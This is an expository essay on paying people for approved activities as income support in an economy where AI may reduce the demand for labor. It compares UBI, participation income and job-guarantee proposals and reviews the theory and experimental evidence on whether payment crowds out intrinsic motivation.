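# Paying People for Approved Activities: Conditional Income Support in an AI Economy and the Evidence on Crowding Out

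## Income support when AI reduces the demand for labor

Conditional income support is money that a government pays to people who do something in return, such as looking for work, studying, volunteering or caring for a relative. An unconditional transfer has no such requirement, and a universal basic income (UBI) is an unconditional transfer to everyone. Governments have long argued over which kind to offer people who cannot earn enough. If artificial intelligence (AI) takes over much of the work that people now do for pay, wages may stop supporting a large part of the population, and governments would face the same choice on a much larger scale.

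People who favor tying income support to approved tasks expect the tasks to give recipients a sense of purpose and to get useful things done. Others worry that payment could weaken people's own desire to study, volunteer or give blood, an effect economists call crowding out. Researchers have tested for this effect in schools, at blood drives and around elections.

### The labor market in late 2026

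US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, but payrolls shrank by 6,000, although forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed the fall in unemployment to people leaving the workforce, which shrank by about 178,000. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought that nearly everyone who wanted a job had one, while Michael Feroli of JPMorgan saw a mix of good and bad news.

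Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The count covers only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway. Announced cuts blamed on AI fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. Building data centers has pushed construction employment about 319,000 jobs above its trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

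Goldman's economists estimate that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). They expect most of the layoffs to come in a recession, because companies have tended to save such cuts for downturns. One in 11 would be around 15 million Americans, roughly seventy times the number of layoffs that companies have so far blamed on AI. Young people may already feel the change. Stanford economists found that hiring of junior and senior workers has diverged in recent years, and that the gap widened steadily over the past year (cited in Sperling and Waldman 2026, *The Solution to the AI Catch-22*).

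AI has not caused mass displacement of workers, and it may not do so. Governments that want to prepare have some time to find out which kinds of support work.

### Unconditional money, ownership and guaranteed jobs

Several people who run AI companies favor income support that doesn't require approved activities. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposes starting with measures that keep people in jobs, such as tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and insurance that tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labor anyway, he writes, a significant part of the labor force will probably need long-term income support. He names a UBI as one way to provide it and suggests that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could fund it. He argues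 that governments have usually had to trade redistribution against growth because growth was fragile, but if AI makes growth fast and robust, the hard part becomes sharing the proceeds.

Amodei also thinks that purpose ultimately matters more than money. But he doubts that policy can supply it directly, and would have governments provide for people and slow job losses while society works out how to live with less paid work. Anyone who shares that doubt has little reason to attach tasks to income support as a way to give recipients a purpose.

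*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" in a world without poverty, where work becomes optional within ten to twenty years. It also reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, changed his mind and said in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough to handle the shifts that AI brings. He now argues for public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", an allotment of AI computing capacity for each citizen. Unlike a fixed payment, either would give people a stake that gains value as the AI economy grows. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in those companies. These ownership schemes differ from a universal basic income (UBI) in where the money comes from and how it grows, but like a UBI, they don't require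 people to complete tasks to receive the money.

The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner make the theoretical case against conditions on income support in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026). If people pick the best of the options open to them, a payment with a condition can never leave them better off than the same payment without it, because the condition removes options and adds none. Kasy and Lehner also argue that people who can count on an income have more bargaining power and can refuse a bad job, leave a bad relationship or stand up to a welfare official. When a benefit depends on employment, losing a job means losing the benefit too, so employees find it harder to demand their rights.

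The argument about options is valid, but it assumes that the payment is the same size with or without conditions and that people judge their own interests well, and it leaves out effects on anyone but the recipient. A conditional payment might be larger because it might win more votes. People may underrate how much they will miss the routine and company of work. And someone deciding whether to care for a neighbor may not fully take into account the benefit to the neighbor. The economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs have worked out formally when such considerations would justify paying people to work or to do something like it.

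Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, rejects both UBI and ownership. In *On AI*, a November 2026 essay, Sperling (2026) argues that the goal should be full employment. He objects that Silicon Valley promoted UBI as a way to cope with permanently higher joblessness when it should have been trying to prevent it, and that the newer plans for an "AI dividend" repeat the mistake. His alternative, proposed in January in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, is for the government to use AI wealth to create millions of "double dignity jobs", decently paid work that gives dignity to the people it serves. Examples include aides for disabled people, early education teachers, school counselors and carers for the old. American schools need more of these workers, as they have one psychologist for every 1,127 students, and 8 million students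 attend schools without a counselor.

Sperling's cost comparison is less convincing. He calculates that the government could support 20 million such jobs at $75,000 each, and add child allowances, wage bonuses and retraining or wage insurance for 50 million people a year, for about $1 trillion less than a UBI costing over $3 trillion. But the UBI figure is the gross cost. Kasy and Lehner point out that when progressive taxes fund a UBI, only people with low incomes gain on balance, because everyone else returns the payment through taxes. The true gap is therefore smaller than Sperling's, and the UBI could even cost less than his plan. His plan would also have the government support the equivalent of about one in eight of today's jobs.

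Members of Congress have proposed job guarantees and similar job-creation programs. Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee, which would pay participants at least $25 an hour in locally administered jobs, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). When she first introduced the resolution in 2021, she presented the guarantee as a right to work that leaders of the civil rights movement had demanded.

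*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill from Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee that would tax AI companies to create jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The tax would apply to either the value of a company's tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, or its revenue from AI services, whichever raises more. The rates would start at 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, and rise as unemployment rises. Writing in The American Prospect, a sponsor of the bill compared retraining without job creation, at a time of mass unemployment, to swimming lessons for passengers on the Titanic. By that reasoning, the tax should create jobs as fast as AI removes them, and slower adoption of AI by big companies would be partly a benefit.

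One pilot provides direct evidence for a job guarantee in a rich country. In Gramatneusiedl, a small Austrian town, the authorities offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident. Nearly everyone accepted, and long-term unemployment almost disappeared. In their brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, Kasy and Lehner, who evaluated the pilot, report large gains in daily structure, social contact and recognition by others, which cash does not reliably provide. The net cost was about 220 euros per participant per month. Kasy and Lehner recommend a basic income as a general floor, with guaranteed jobs for people who have been shut out of work, because they benefit most from the company and structure.

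### Proposals to pay for other activities

A guaranteed job is a conditional payment because the wage comes only after the work. Some proposals also make payment conditional, but on a wider range of activities. They differ in which activities they pay for, who decides what counts, and, most of all, what happens to a person who declines. The *income floor* is the part of a person's support that no condition can take away, and an *activity supplement* is a payment for an activity on top of that floor.

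The British economist Anthony Atkinson, who studied poverty and inequality, proposed a participation income in his 1996 article *The Case for a Participation Income*. He wanted to reduce the role of means-tested benefits, which shrink as a recipient earns more and which many entitled people never claim. A basic income would have done this, but Atkinson thought its supporters would have to compromise to win political backing. His participation income would also go to each individual without a means test, but only if they met certain conditions.

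The condition was a social contribution, broadly defined. Employees, the self-employed and job seekers would qualify, as would people in approved education or training, those caring for children or for elderly or disabled relatives, and those doing approved voluntary work. People who were past pension age or too ill or disabled to contribute would also receive the money. In his 2015 book *Inequality: What Can Be Done?*, Atkinson returned to the idea and suggested a full contribution of about 35 hours a week, which people could make up from several activities, with a part payment for those who did less. In practice the condition would exclude few people besides those who devote themselves entirely to leisure.

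Under Atkinson's scheme, the state decides which activities count, because someone has to approve the courses and charities. Critics have doubted that any agency could check such contributions at a reasonable cost. A person who refused to contribute would lose the participation income but keep any other benefits the law allowed, since Atkinson wanted to add to existing social protection, not replace it. The amount left would vary by country. In an economy where few people earn wages and unemployment insurance has run out, the participation income might be most of what a person lives on. Refusing to contribute would then cost that person far more than it would have in the labor market of 1996.

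Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in AI companies and the founding president of Google China, proposed a "conditional universal basic income" in response to the prospect of mass unemployment (Lee, 2017, *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*). It would go to people in financial need who either made an effort to train for a new job or committed to a certain number of hours of "service of love", such as accompanying an old person to the doctor, mentoring in an orphanage or sponsoring a member of Alcoholics Anonymous. Lee expected this volunteer work to turn into the real jobs of the future, because AI could not do it, society needed it and it would give people a purpose. High taxes on wealthy companies would pay for the scheme.

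Despite its name, Lee's payment would be neither universal nor a basic income as advocates use the term, because it has a means test and a work requirement. The government would fund it, but Lee did not say who would approve the training or count the hours. Lee's proposal is the harshest of those that pay people for activities because it has no income floor. A person in need who neither trained nor volunteered would not receive the payment and could be left without enough to live on.

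Lee takes a softer position in *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income*. He first calls for a guarantee that no one goes hungry or lacks shelter or basic health care, and only then suggests that governments consider paying people who volunteer. He still opposes a UBI because, he argues, its Silicon Valley supporters imagine displaced workers as entrepreneurs like themselves. He thinks a former truck driver will probably use the money to move into another job that is about to disappear, because most people cannot predict which occupations will survive. This argument is more about retraining than income, and it relies on Lee's estimate that about half of all jobs would disappear within a decade. An unemployment rate of 4.0% does little to support that estimate.

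Lee described the payment most fully in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, as a "social investment stipend", a decent government salary for people who spend their time on care work, community service or education. Care work would include raising young children and looking after an aging parent, community service would resemble what non-profit groups now do, and education would range from vocational training to courses that turn a hobby into a career. Lee meant the requirement to contribute as a statement of values, a way to reward the compassion that markets underpay. The activities closely resemble those on Atkinson's list, but Atkinson's payment would also go to people in ordinary jobs, while Lee's stipend would replace a wage. People who declined the stipend would depend on any separate subsistence guarantee that existed.

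Another proposal is for a more distant future in which AI and robots can do practically every job. Everyone would receive a UBI that covers a minimum of goods and services, and people could earn credits on top of it by doing things that improve their own lives. These could include taking courses in emotional skills, overcoming a fear, meeting a fitness goal, learning to farm, or becoming very good at music, mathematics or a sport. The credits would buy things that would still be scarce, such as antiques or a house in a beautiful place. People who declined to take part would miss out on these extras but keep the UBI.

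This design has the clearest income floor, but the judges would be the governments, companies or AI systems that control the production of goods, which is an uncomfortable arrangement. They would be paying people for changes in character, and it is hard to see how anyone would verify that a person gets angry less often. The design also assumes that people who start for the credits will come to value the effort for itself and care less about the scarce goods that drew them in, which is the opposite of crowding out.

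A plan closer to present institutions combines a basic payment with a supplement for useful work. Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework for AI's effects on jobs, with responses that grow as unemployment rises. At around 10% unemployment, it recommends monthly payments to cover food, housing and health care for displaced workers whose unemployment insurance has run out and for new entrants to the labor market who can document an unsuccessful job search. People who opt into roles with labor shortages, such as health care, teaching, elder care, infrastructure and ecosystem restoration, would receive a higher benefit. The government's list of shortages would determine which work earns the supplement, and people who decline these roles would keep the basic payment. The basic payment is still partly conditional, since new entrants must document their job search to receive it.

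Anthropic names UBI and AI wealth funds as possible responses to unemployment above any historical peak, but does not yet endorse them. It also warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one by entrenching a link between income and employment that society might need to loosen. Conditional payments are open to the same objection, because a scheme that pays people for approved activities while most people still have jobs could be hard to end later, when there might be more reason to let people choose how to spend their time.

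### What field experiments can settle

The proposals rest on different guesses about how people respond to payment, and researchers can test some of those guesses. They usually do this with a field experiment, in which they change something for one group of people going about their ordinary lives and compare them with a group for whom nothing was changed. In most such experiments, researchers assign people to groups by lottery. In the German basic income trial that Kasy and Lehner describe for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, recipients got 1,200 euros a month for three years. The researchers found essentially no effect on whether recipients had a job.

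People who do not receive the payment form the control group, and they show what would have happened without it. Suppose a government starts paying volunteers in a year when many people lose their jobs, and volunteering rises. Some of the new volunteers would have volunteered anyway because they had more free time. The control group lives through the same year without the payment, so the difference between the groups is the *additional activity*, meaning activity that happened because of the payment. Assigning people by lottery matters as much as comparing the groups, because if people could choose to join the paid group, the keenest volunteers would join it, and the difference would include volunteering they would have done without the payment.

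A small trial can miss a real effect because people differ, and chance can leave one group a little more motivated or able than the other. Researchers often state effects in standard deviations (σ), a measure of how widely people are spread around the average. An effect of 0.1σ on test scores moves a student from the 50th to about the 54th percentile, which would be a worthwhile gain across a whole country. With 50 students in each group, however, chance alone typically makes the two averages differ by about √(2/50) = 0.2σ, twice that effect. By the usual statistical standard, such a trial would detect a true effect of 0.1σ less than one time in ten. To detect it four times in five, researchers need nearly 1,600 students in each group.

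A small trial that finds no harm from payment may have missed some. Small trials can also exaggerate effects, because only unusually large differences reach statistical significance in them, and significant results tend to be the ones published. The problem grows when researchers assign whole schools or towns to a group. Pupils in one school share teachers and neighborhoods, so a thousand pupils in four schools provide much less information than a thousand sampled individually. The Austrian job guarantee pilot took place in a single town, which Kasy and Lehner compared with a weighted average of similar municipalities. If a nearby factory had opened or closed in those years, the result could have looked like an effect of the program.

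## How a payment can weaken the motivation to do something

People usually do more of an activity when someone pays them for it. Economists call this the price effect, and employers rely on it when they offer extra pay for night shifts. But payment can also reduce people's own wish to do the activity, which is called crowding out. If the reduction is small, crowding out is partial, and people still do more than they would unpaid, though less than the price effect alone would produce. If the reduction is large, they do less than they would unpaid.

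Psychologists and economists have proposed four main explanations for why payment can weaken motivation. People may feel that the payer now controls what they do, and lose interest. They may take the offer of money as a sign that the activity is unpleasant. They may worry about looking greedy. Or they may stop seeing the activity as a duty and treat it as a deal they can turn down. These explanations predict weaker motivation in different situations and at different times, so evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

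### Loss of interest and autonomy

In the 1960s most psychologists who studied motivation believed that rewards and punishments controlled behavior. They expected that people who stopped receiving a reward for an activity would return to doing it as much as they had before the reward began. Edward Deci, a social psychologist, suspected that people who enjoyed the activity would do less of it than before the reward. He tested this in three small experiments, published in 1971, which Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) describe in *Beyond Reinforcement*.

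In one of them, 24 participants came to three sessions on different days and assembled blocks into shapes shown in drawings. Partway through each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. Participants could keep working on the puzzles, read magazines or do whatever else they liked, while an observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. Deci used this time as his measure of intrinsic motivation, since nobody was paying the participants or, as far as they knew, watching them.

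In the second session one group earned $1 for each puzzle solved, while the other worked unpaid. In the third, the experimenter told the paid group that the budget had run out. Both groups spent less free time on the puzzles in the third session than in the first, but the drop was larger in the paid group.

Deci made a similar comparison at a college newspaper, where two teams of four people wrote headlines. One team received 50 cents a headline for three weeks and then learned that there was no more money. In the following weeks, the team that was never paid kept getting faster, while the formerly paid team improved little and tended to miss work more often. The last experiment used the puzzles again, with praise instead of money. The free time people spent on the puzzles did not decline among those who were praised, but it did among those who were not.

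Deci and Richard Ryan later developed the explanation into cognitive evaluation theory. People enjoy an activity partly because they feel they chose it and are good at it. A payment that depends on doing the activity can change how they explain their own behavior, from "I do this because it's interesting" to "I do this for the money", so they lose their reason to do it when the money stops. Praise, by contrast, can strengthen motivation because it makes people feel more capable and they seldom experience it as an attempt to control them.

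If this theory is right, the harm should appear after the payment ends. Deci never disputed that money gets people to do more while it lasts. The harm should also be limited to activities that people already enjoy, because they cannot lose an interest they never had. In a review of the research, *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, Promberger and Marteau (2013) report that rewards do not reduce persistence at boring tasks and may slightly increase it. A child who reads every night therefore has more motivation to lose from a reading bonus than a child who never reads. Unexpected rewards also do no harm, presumably because people cannot have been working for them.

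The original experiments are weak evidence for this theory. The effect in the puzzle experiment was only marginally significant. The newspaper experiment compared just two teams, so one writer having a bad month could have produced much of the difference. People may also have done less because they were annoyed to learn that their pay was ending, or because they felt they had done enough puzzles. Calder (1975) criticized the methods four years later in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*. The case for the theory rests on similar experiments that many other laboratories have since run.

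A more recent experiment suggests that people can notice an attempt to control them and still go along with it. In *Do nudges crowd out prosocial behavior?*, Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög (2021) gave about 1,100 people online 50 cents each, which they could keep or give to UNICEF, the UN children's agency. Some of them faced a nudge, such as a preselected option to donate or a statement that about 80% of people give in similar situations. Without a nudge, 46% donated. The share was higher in all six nudged groups, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. About two-thirds of the people who faced a nudge thought it was an attempt to manipulate them, and those two-thirds donated about as often as people without a nudge. The stakes were tiny and nobody was paid to donate, so the study is only indirect evidence about conditional payments.

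### Payment as bad news

A child whose parents offer money for reading a book may suspect that the book is dull. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) presents a formal economic model of this suspicion. In the model, a person decides whether to take on a task, knowing only roughly how hard or unpleasant it will be. A payer, who wants the task done, knows more about it and can offer a bonus. She offers more when the task is unattractive, because she fears that the other person has noticed and will refuse. The other person understands this, so a generous offer makes the task look worse.

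The person accepts if p(V + b) is at least c, where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to them, b is the bonus and c is their estimate of how burdensome the effort will be. A larger bonus raises p(V + b), but it also raises c. Bénabou and Tirole prove that a larger bonus still makes people more likely to accept. If it did not, the payer could get the same result with a smaller bonus and would never offer the larger one. But the person's opinion of the task stays lower after the bonus is gone.

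Suppose a woman thinks a bookkeeping course would be worth $1,000 to her and that attending would cost her $900 in effort. She would enroll without payment. The government then offers $300 to anyone who attends, and she concludes that the course must be harder than she thought, so she raises her estimate of the cost to $1,200. She still enrolls, because the course and the payment together are worth $1,300 to her. When the government stops paying, she skips the follow-on course, which she would have taken if nobody had ever offered her money.

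With this kind of crowding out, a payment should have a weak effect while it lasts and a negative effect afterward. The harm could also spread to related activities. In Bénabou and Tirole's example, a bonus for math homework may put a student off physics homework too.

A payment weakens motivation in this way only if the payer knows something about the task or the person's ability that the person does not, and is more inclined to pay when that information is unfavorable. If payers offer money mainly for promising tasks or to promising people, the offer is good news and strengthens motivation. A government rarely knows better than a daughter how tiring it is to look after her father, so a carer's allowance should not change her view of the work. But the government may well know more than an unemployed driver about whether a training course leads to jobs. A supplement for jobs with labor shortages,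 like the one in Anthropic's framework, openly identifies work that too few people want, though many applicants will already know that.

In the model, payers offer the most money to the people least likely to do the task, so a researcher who compares paid and unpaid people may conclude that money reduces effort even when it increases it. Assigning payments by lottery removes this bias but creates a smaller one, because people who know that a lottery decided whether they would be paid have less reason to infer anything from the offer. An experiment may therefore understate the harm that the same payment would do if officials chose who received it.

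### A spoiled image

People also volunteer, vote and give because others will think well of them. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, note that typically less than 1% of charitable gifts are anonymous. They also cite Patricia Funk's study of voting by mail in Switzerland, which made voting easier but hid who had voted. Turnout did not rise overall and fell in small communes, where neighbors would have been most likely to notice who went to the polls.

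In Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 model, a person chooses how much to contribute by weighing the good they do, the money they receive, the effort, and what others will think. They choose the amount *a* that gives the largest value of

(v_a + v_y · y) · a − C(a) + μ_a · E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y · E(v_y | a, y)

where

- a is how much the person does, such as hours of volunteering;
- y is the payment for each unit of a;
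- v_a is how much the person values contributing for its own sake, and v_y is how much they value money. Both differ from person to person, and nobody else can see them;
- C(a) is the cost of doing a in time and effort;
- E(v_a | a, y) is other people's best guess at v_a, given that the person does a when the payment is y, and E(v_y | a, y) is their best guess at v_y;
- μ_a is how much the person cares about looking public-spirited, and μ_y is how much they care about not looking greedy. Both are larger when more people will see or remember what the person did.

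Unpaid volunteering is good evidence that a person cares about the cause and no evidence of how much they like money. A payment attracts people who want the money. Onlookers cannot tell them from the other volunteers, so they start to suspect every volunteer of being greedier than average. They may also give volunteers less credit for public spirit, although this effect can go either way because refusing to help even for money looks worse than refusing to help for free. If volunteering improves a person's reputation less than it used to, some people who care about the cause but little about money will stop. Total volunteering falls if the hours lost when they stop exceed the hours the newcomers add.

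One of the cases that Bénabou and Tirole graph shows how large the fall can be. They assume that the average v_a is 4 and the average v_y is 1, that people care a lot about looking public-spirited (μ_a = 14.6) and not at all about looking greedy (μ_y = 0), and that people differ five times as much in public spirit as in their desire for money. If the cost of effort is a²/2, the average contribution is

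4 + y + 14.6 / (1 + 0.04y²)

The y in the middle is the price effect. The last term is the contribution people make for the sake of their image, and it shrinks as the payment grows. With no payment, the average contribution is 18.6. A payment of 1 raises it slightly, to 19.0, but a payment of 7 reduces it to 15.9. Contributions return to their unpaid level only when the payment reaches about 12.6. If μ_y were large instead, even the smallest payment could reduce contributions. These numbers illustrate what is possible and are not estimates of actual behavior.

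This explanation predicts that a payment will weaken motivation while it is offered, most of all among people who care most about how others see them. It predicts little or no harm when the activity earns no admiration, when few people would notice, or when the payment is large. Keeping the payment private does not remove the problem entirely, because people also judge themselves by what they have done. Someone who took money for visiting a lonely neighbor may later wonder why they went. Public praise can fail for a similar reason, since onlookers may suspect that a person helped in order to win it.

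Conditional income support would pay people who have lost their wages, and the model implies that crowding out would be less likely among them than among the financially comfortable donors and volunteers whom researchers have often studied. People with little money value it more, so the average v_y is higher and the price effect is stronger. Taking a payment is also weaker evidence of a person's character when almost everyone needs it.

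The motivation to volunteer also depends on how many others do. When few people volunteer, those who do gain honor, which shrinks as more people join. When nearly everyone volunteers, people mainly want to avoid the shame of being the exception, and the pressure on the rest grows as more people join. Bénabou and Tirole show that incentives have a larger effect when shame dominates. If almost everyone qualified for a participation income, people who declined to contribute might face this shame as well as losing the money.

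### A moral duty turned into a purchase

The British social researcher Richard Titmuss made the best-known argument against paying for good deeds in his 1970 book *The Gift Relationship*. He compared Britain, where people gave blood for free, with the United States, where many donors were paid. He argued that a market in blood weakens people's sense of obligation to strangers, so paying donors could reduce the supply. He also thought that payment lowered the quality of the blood, because people who need the money have a reason to hide an illness. Later trials of paying blood donors have mostly not found the fall in supply that Titmuss feared.

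The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that a market for blood only adds an option. People can still give blood for free, and he did not see why other people's right to sell theirs should stop them. Kasy and Lehner similarly argue that a condition removes options and adds none. Titmuss's defenders reply that a market changes the option of giving for free, because a donor who once gave something money could not buy now gives the equivalent of $50 if that is what blood sells for.

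Bruno Frey, a Swiss economist, brought Titmuss's argument and cognitive evaluation theory into economics as "motivation crowding theory". In his account, a payment has a price effect and also changes intrinsic motivation, and the total effect depends on which is larger. Intrinsic motivation falls when people experience the payment as controlling and can rise when they experience it as support or recognition, which Frey calls crowding in. He counted altruism and civic duty as intrinsic motivation, as well as enjoyment, so his theory covers many things people do without enjoying them.

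His best-known evidence comes from a survey with Felix Oberholzer-Gee in Switzerland, where the government was looking for a place to store nuclear waste. According to Promberger and Marteau, about half of the residents accepted a site near their homes when the question did not mention money, but only about a quarter did when the researchers added compensation. Many who accepted at first probably felt that somebody had to take the waste. Once they were offered money, they could consider whether it was enough. The survey measured what people said they would accept, not what they did, and some residents may have taken the compensation as a sign that the site was dangerous.

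The psychologists James Heyman and Dan Ariely describe the same change as a move from a "social market", where nobody expects payment, to a "money market", where people compare the payment with the effort. This suggests that introducing a small payment should reduce the activity, but raising an existing payment should increase it. The change may also outlast the payment. When Israeli day-care centers stopped fining parents who collected their children late, the parents did not become as punctual as they had been before the fines.

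*Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* (Bowles, 2008) also describes a slower process, in which people living under incentives gradually become more self-interested. A short experiment could not detect this change, and a national scheme lasting decades would be more likely to cause it than a trial of a few months.

A payment can remove a sense of duty only where people already felt one. This explanation therefore applies to volunteering, voting, blood donation and perhaps the care of relatives. It has little to do with learning the guitar or getting fit, which people do mainly for themselves. Atkinson's and Lee's lists of approved activities include both kinds.

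### The laboratory evidence and what it covers

By the 1990s psychologists had run enough experiments like Deci's to combine them in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. Two research groups did so and reached opposite conclusions.

In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined about 100 studies and found that rewards did not reduce intrinsic motivation overall, and that praise increased it. The one harmful case they found was a small reduction when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task, however well they did it. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan responded in 1999 with a meta-analysis of 128 studies. After the rewards ended, people who had received them for working on a task spent 0.40 standard deviations (σ) less free time on it than people who had not, enough to move an average participant from the 50th to about the 34th percentile.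 The reduction was 0.36σ when the reward was for completing the task and 0.28σ when it was for doing the task well. Praise increased free time on the task by 0.33σ. Rewards for working on a task or completing it also lowered people's ratings of how interesting it was, but by less than half as much.

Cameron and Pierce (1996), in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, maintained that rewards do harm only in narrow circumstances that are easy to avoid. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called Cameron and Pierce's 1994 analysis seriously flawed. Much of the disagreement was over which studies to count. Cameron and Pierce included experiments with dull tasks, where rewards do no harm, and these moved the average effect toward zero. Deci and colleagues argued that the question had only ever been about interesting tasks.

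For income support, the two meta-analyses disagree less than they appear to. Both, including Cameron and Pierce's, found harm when people liked the task and the reward was tangible, expected and given for taking part. A teacher can avoid these conditions by praising pupils or rewarding good work, but a government that pays people for approved activities cannot easily do so. About half of the studies used children, the rest used college students, and nearly all used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing. None tested whether an adult who had volunteered at a hospice for ten years would stop if a payment was introduced and then withdrawn.

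Promberger and Marteau explain why psychologists and economists often seem to contradict each other about crowding out. Psychologists choose tasks that people already enjoy and look for a drop in motivation after the reward ends. Economists study cases where one person gives up something for someone else's benefit, such as volunteering or working hard for an employer. They look for any effect opposite to the price effect, usually while the payment is still available. The same payment could therefore count as crowding out under one definition but not the other.

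Most of the health behavior Promberger and Marteau examined is neither enjoyable in itself nor done mainly for others. Smokers who want to quit, for example, would do so mostly for their own benefit but struggle with self-control. A payment can help by adding an immediate reward to a distant one. In a review of 19 studies, smokers who received payments were more likely to quit while the payments lasted, and no less likely than others to be smoke-free afterward. The largest of these trials still found a benefit after 15 months. Nine weight-loss trials found no difference between paid and unpaid groups after payments ended. College students who had been paid to go to the gym still went more often than others after the payments stopped, and children who had earned stickers for eating a vegetable liked it more than children in the control group.

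For many people, studying for an exam or finishing a training course is like quitting smoking. Reading, for someone who enjoys it, is more like solving Deci's puzzles, while volunteering and caring for a neighbor resemble the cases economists study. Designers of a scheme that pays for all of these activities should not expect the same result from each, or even from two people doing the same activity.

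Promberger and Marteau count a payment that increases an activity as evidence against crowding out as economists define it. But an increase shows only that crowding out was too small to reverse the price effect, not that there was none. If volunteering rises by 17% after a government starts paying for it, the price effect may have been weak, or it may have been strong but mostly canceled by crowding out. To separate the two, researchers would need to know how payment affects people who had no intrinsic motivation to begin with, or to follow the volunteers after the payments stop.

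### What crowding out would cost a volunteering scheme

Partial crowding out matters for a government's budget even when a payment appears to work. In an invented example, 300 of a town's 1,000 adults each volunteer 4 hours a week, 1,200 hours in total. The government starts paying them $10 an hour.

If hours rise to 1,800 a week, the government pays $18,000 a week and gets 600 additional hours, so each additional hour costs $30. That is three times the hourly rate even without crowding out, because $12,000 of the money goes to people for hours they were already giving. If partial crowding out limits the total to 1,400 hours, the government pays $14,000 for 200 additional hours, or $70 each. It spends about 22% less than in the first case but gets two-thirds fewer additional hours.

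| | Hours a week | Weekly cost | Additional hours | Cost per additional hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | 1,200 | $0 | – | – |
| Price effect only | 1,800 | $18,000 | 600 | $30 |
| Partial crowding out | 1,400 | $14,000 | 200 | $70 |

The cost of each additional hour is the hourly payment times all paid hours, divided by the number of additional hours. The more people already do an activity, the more it costs to get additional activity by paying everyone who does it.

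Ending the scheme can make the result worse. Suppose the government runs the scheme with partial crowding out for 50 weeks, which produces 10,000 additional hours for $700,000. When it stops paying, hours fall to 1,000 a week, 200 fewer than before the scheme, because some of the original volunteers no longer want to work unpaid. After another 50 weeks, the town has lost as many hours as the scheme added. If volunteering still does not recover, the government will have spent $700,000 to reduce it. An evaluation covering only the weeks of payment would count the added hours but miss the later loss.

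The cost per additional hour can also make a scheme look worse than it is. If the volunteers have no wages and the government would have supported them anyway, the $12,000 a week for existing hours is not wasted, because it serves as income support. The additional activity then costs only what the scheme spends beyond what the government would have spent on supporting them. But if the payment comes on top of a generous income floor, the full $30 or $70 is the right figure.

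### Four tests for the field experiments

To find out whether paying people would weaken their motivation, researchers need to measure more than how much people do while the money is on offer.

If people offered the payment do less of the activity than the control group while the money is available, that would point to a spoiled image or a lost sense of duty, the two explanations that predict immediate harm. If they do more, the price effect is larger than any crowding out, and the size of the increase determines the cost of each additional hour. The comparison has to include everyone who could have earned the payment, since counting only those who took it would miss the people who stopped because of it.

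If the paid group is less active than the control group after payment stops, people have lost some of the motivation they started with. If the two groups are equally active, the payment raised activity only while it lasted and did no lasting damage. If the paid group remains more active, people have formed a habit or discovered that they like the activity. Deci measured this within days in his puzzle experiments, but a person's interest may recover or keep declining for months, so longer follow-ups are more informative. The result matters less for a permanent payment than for a temporary one, although people will leave even permanent schemes and governments will cut them.

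A payment can lower the quality of what people do. A payment for each book read can lead a child to pick short books. Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence that people who receive money for solving problems choose easier ones. A volunteer who visits an old man for the money may spend the hour on their phone. Many schemes would pay for hours or attendance because these are easy to count, and a rise in either could hide a fall in what people achieve. Researchers therefore need a measure that the payment does not depend on, such as reading comprehension, the health of the person receiving care, or the safety of donated blood.

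Paying people for one activity can change how much they do unpaid. Someone with limited time who starts earning money at a food bank may stop coaching the local football team. If 600 additional paid hours replace 400 unpaid ones, the town gains only 200 hours. People may also come to expect money for similar activities or, if the paid activity introduces them to their neighbors, start helping those neighbors for free. Government payment records don't show these changes because people report only the hours they are paid for. Researchers have to ask both people who are paid and people who are not how they spend the rest of their time.

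## Paying students for reading and for grades

Schools are a good place to look for crowding out because some children enjoy reading and studying while others find them a chore. Study is also on most lists of activities that governments might pay adults for.

### Dallas, New York and Chicago

The Harvard economist Roland Fryer ran the best-known trials. *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) describes programs that ran in 203 schools in three American cities between 2007 and 2009. They involved about 27,000 students and distributed $9.4 million. Schools volunteered, and a lottery chose about half of them to pay their students for one school year. The rest were the control group.

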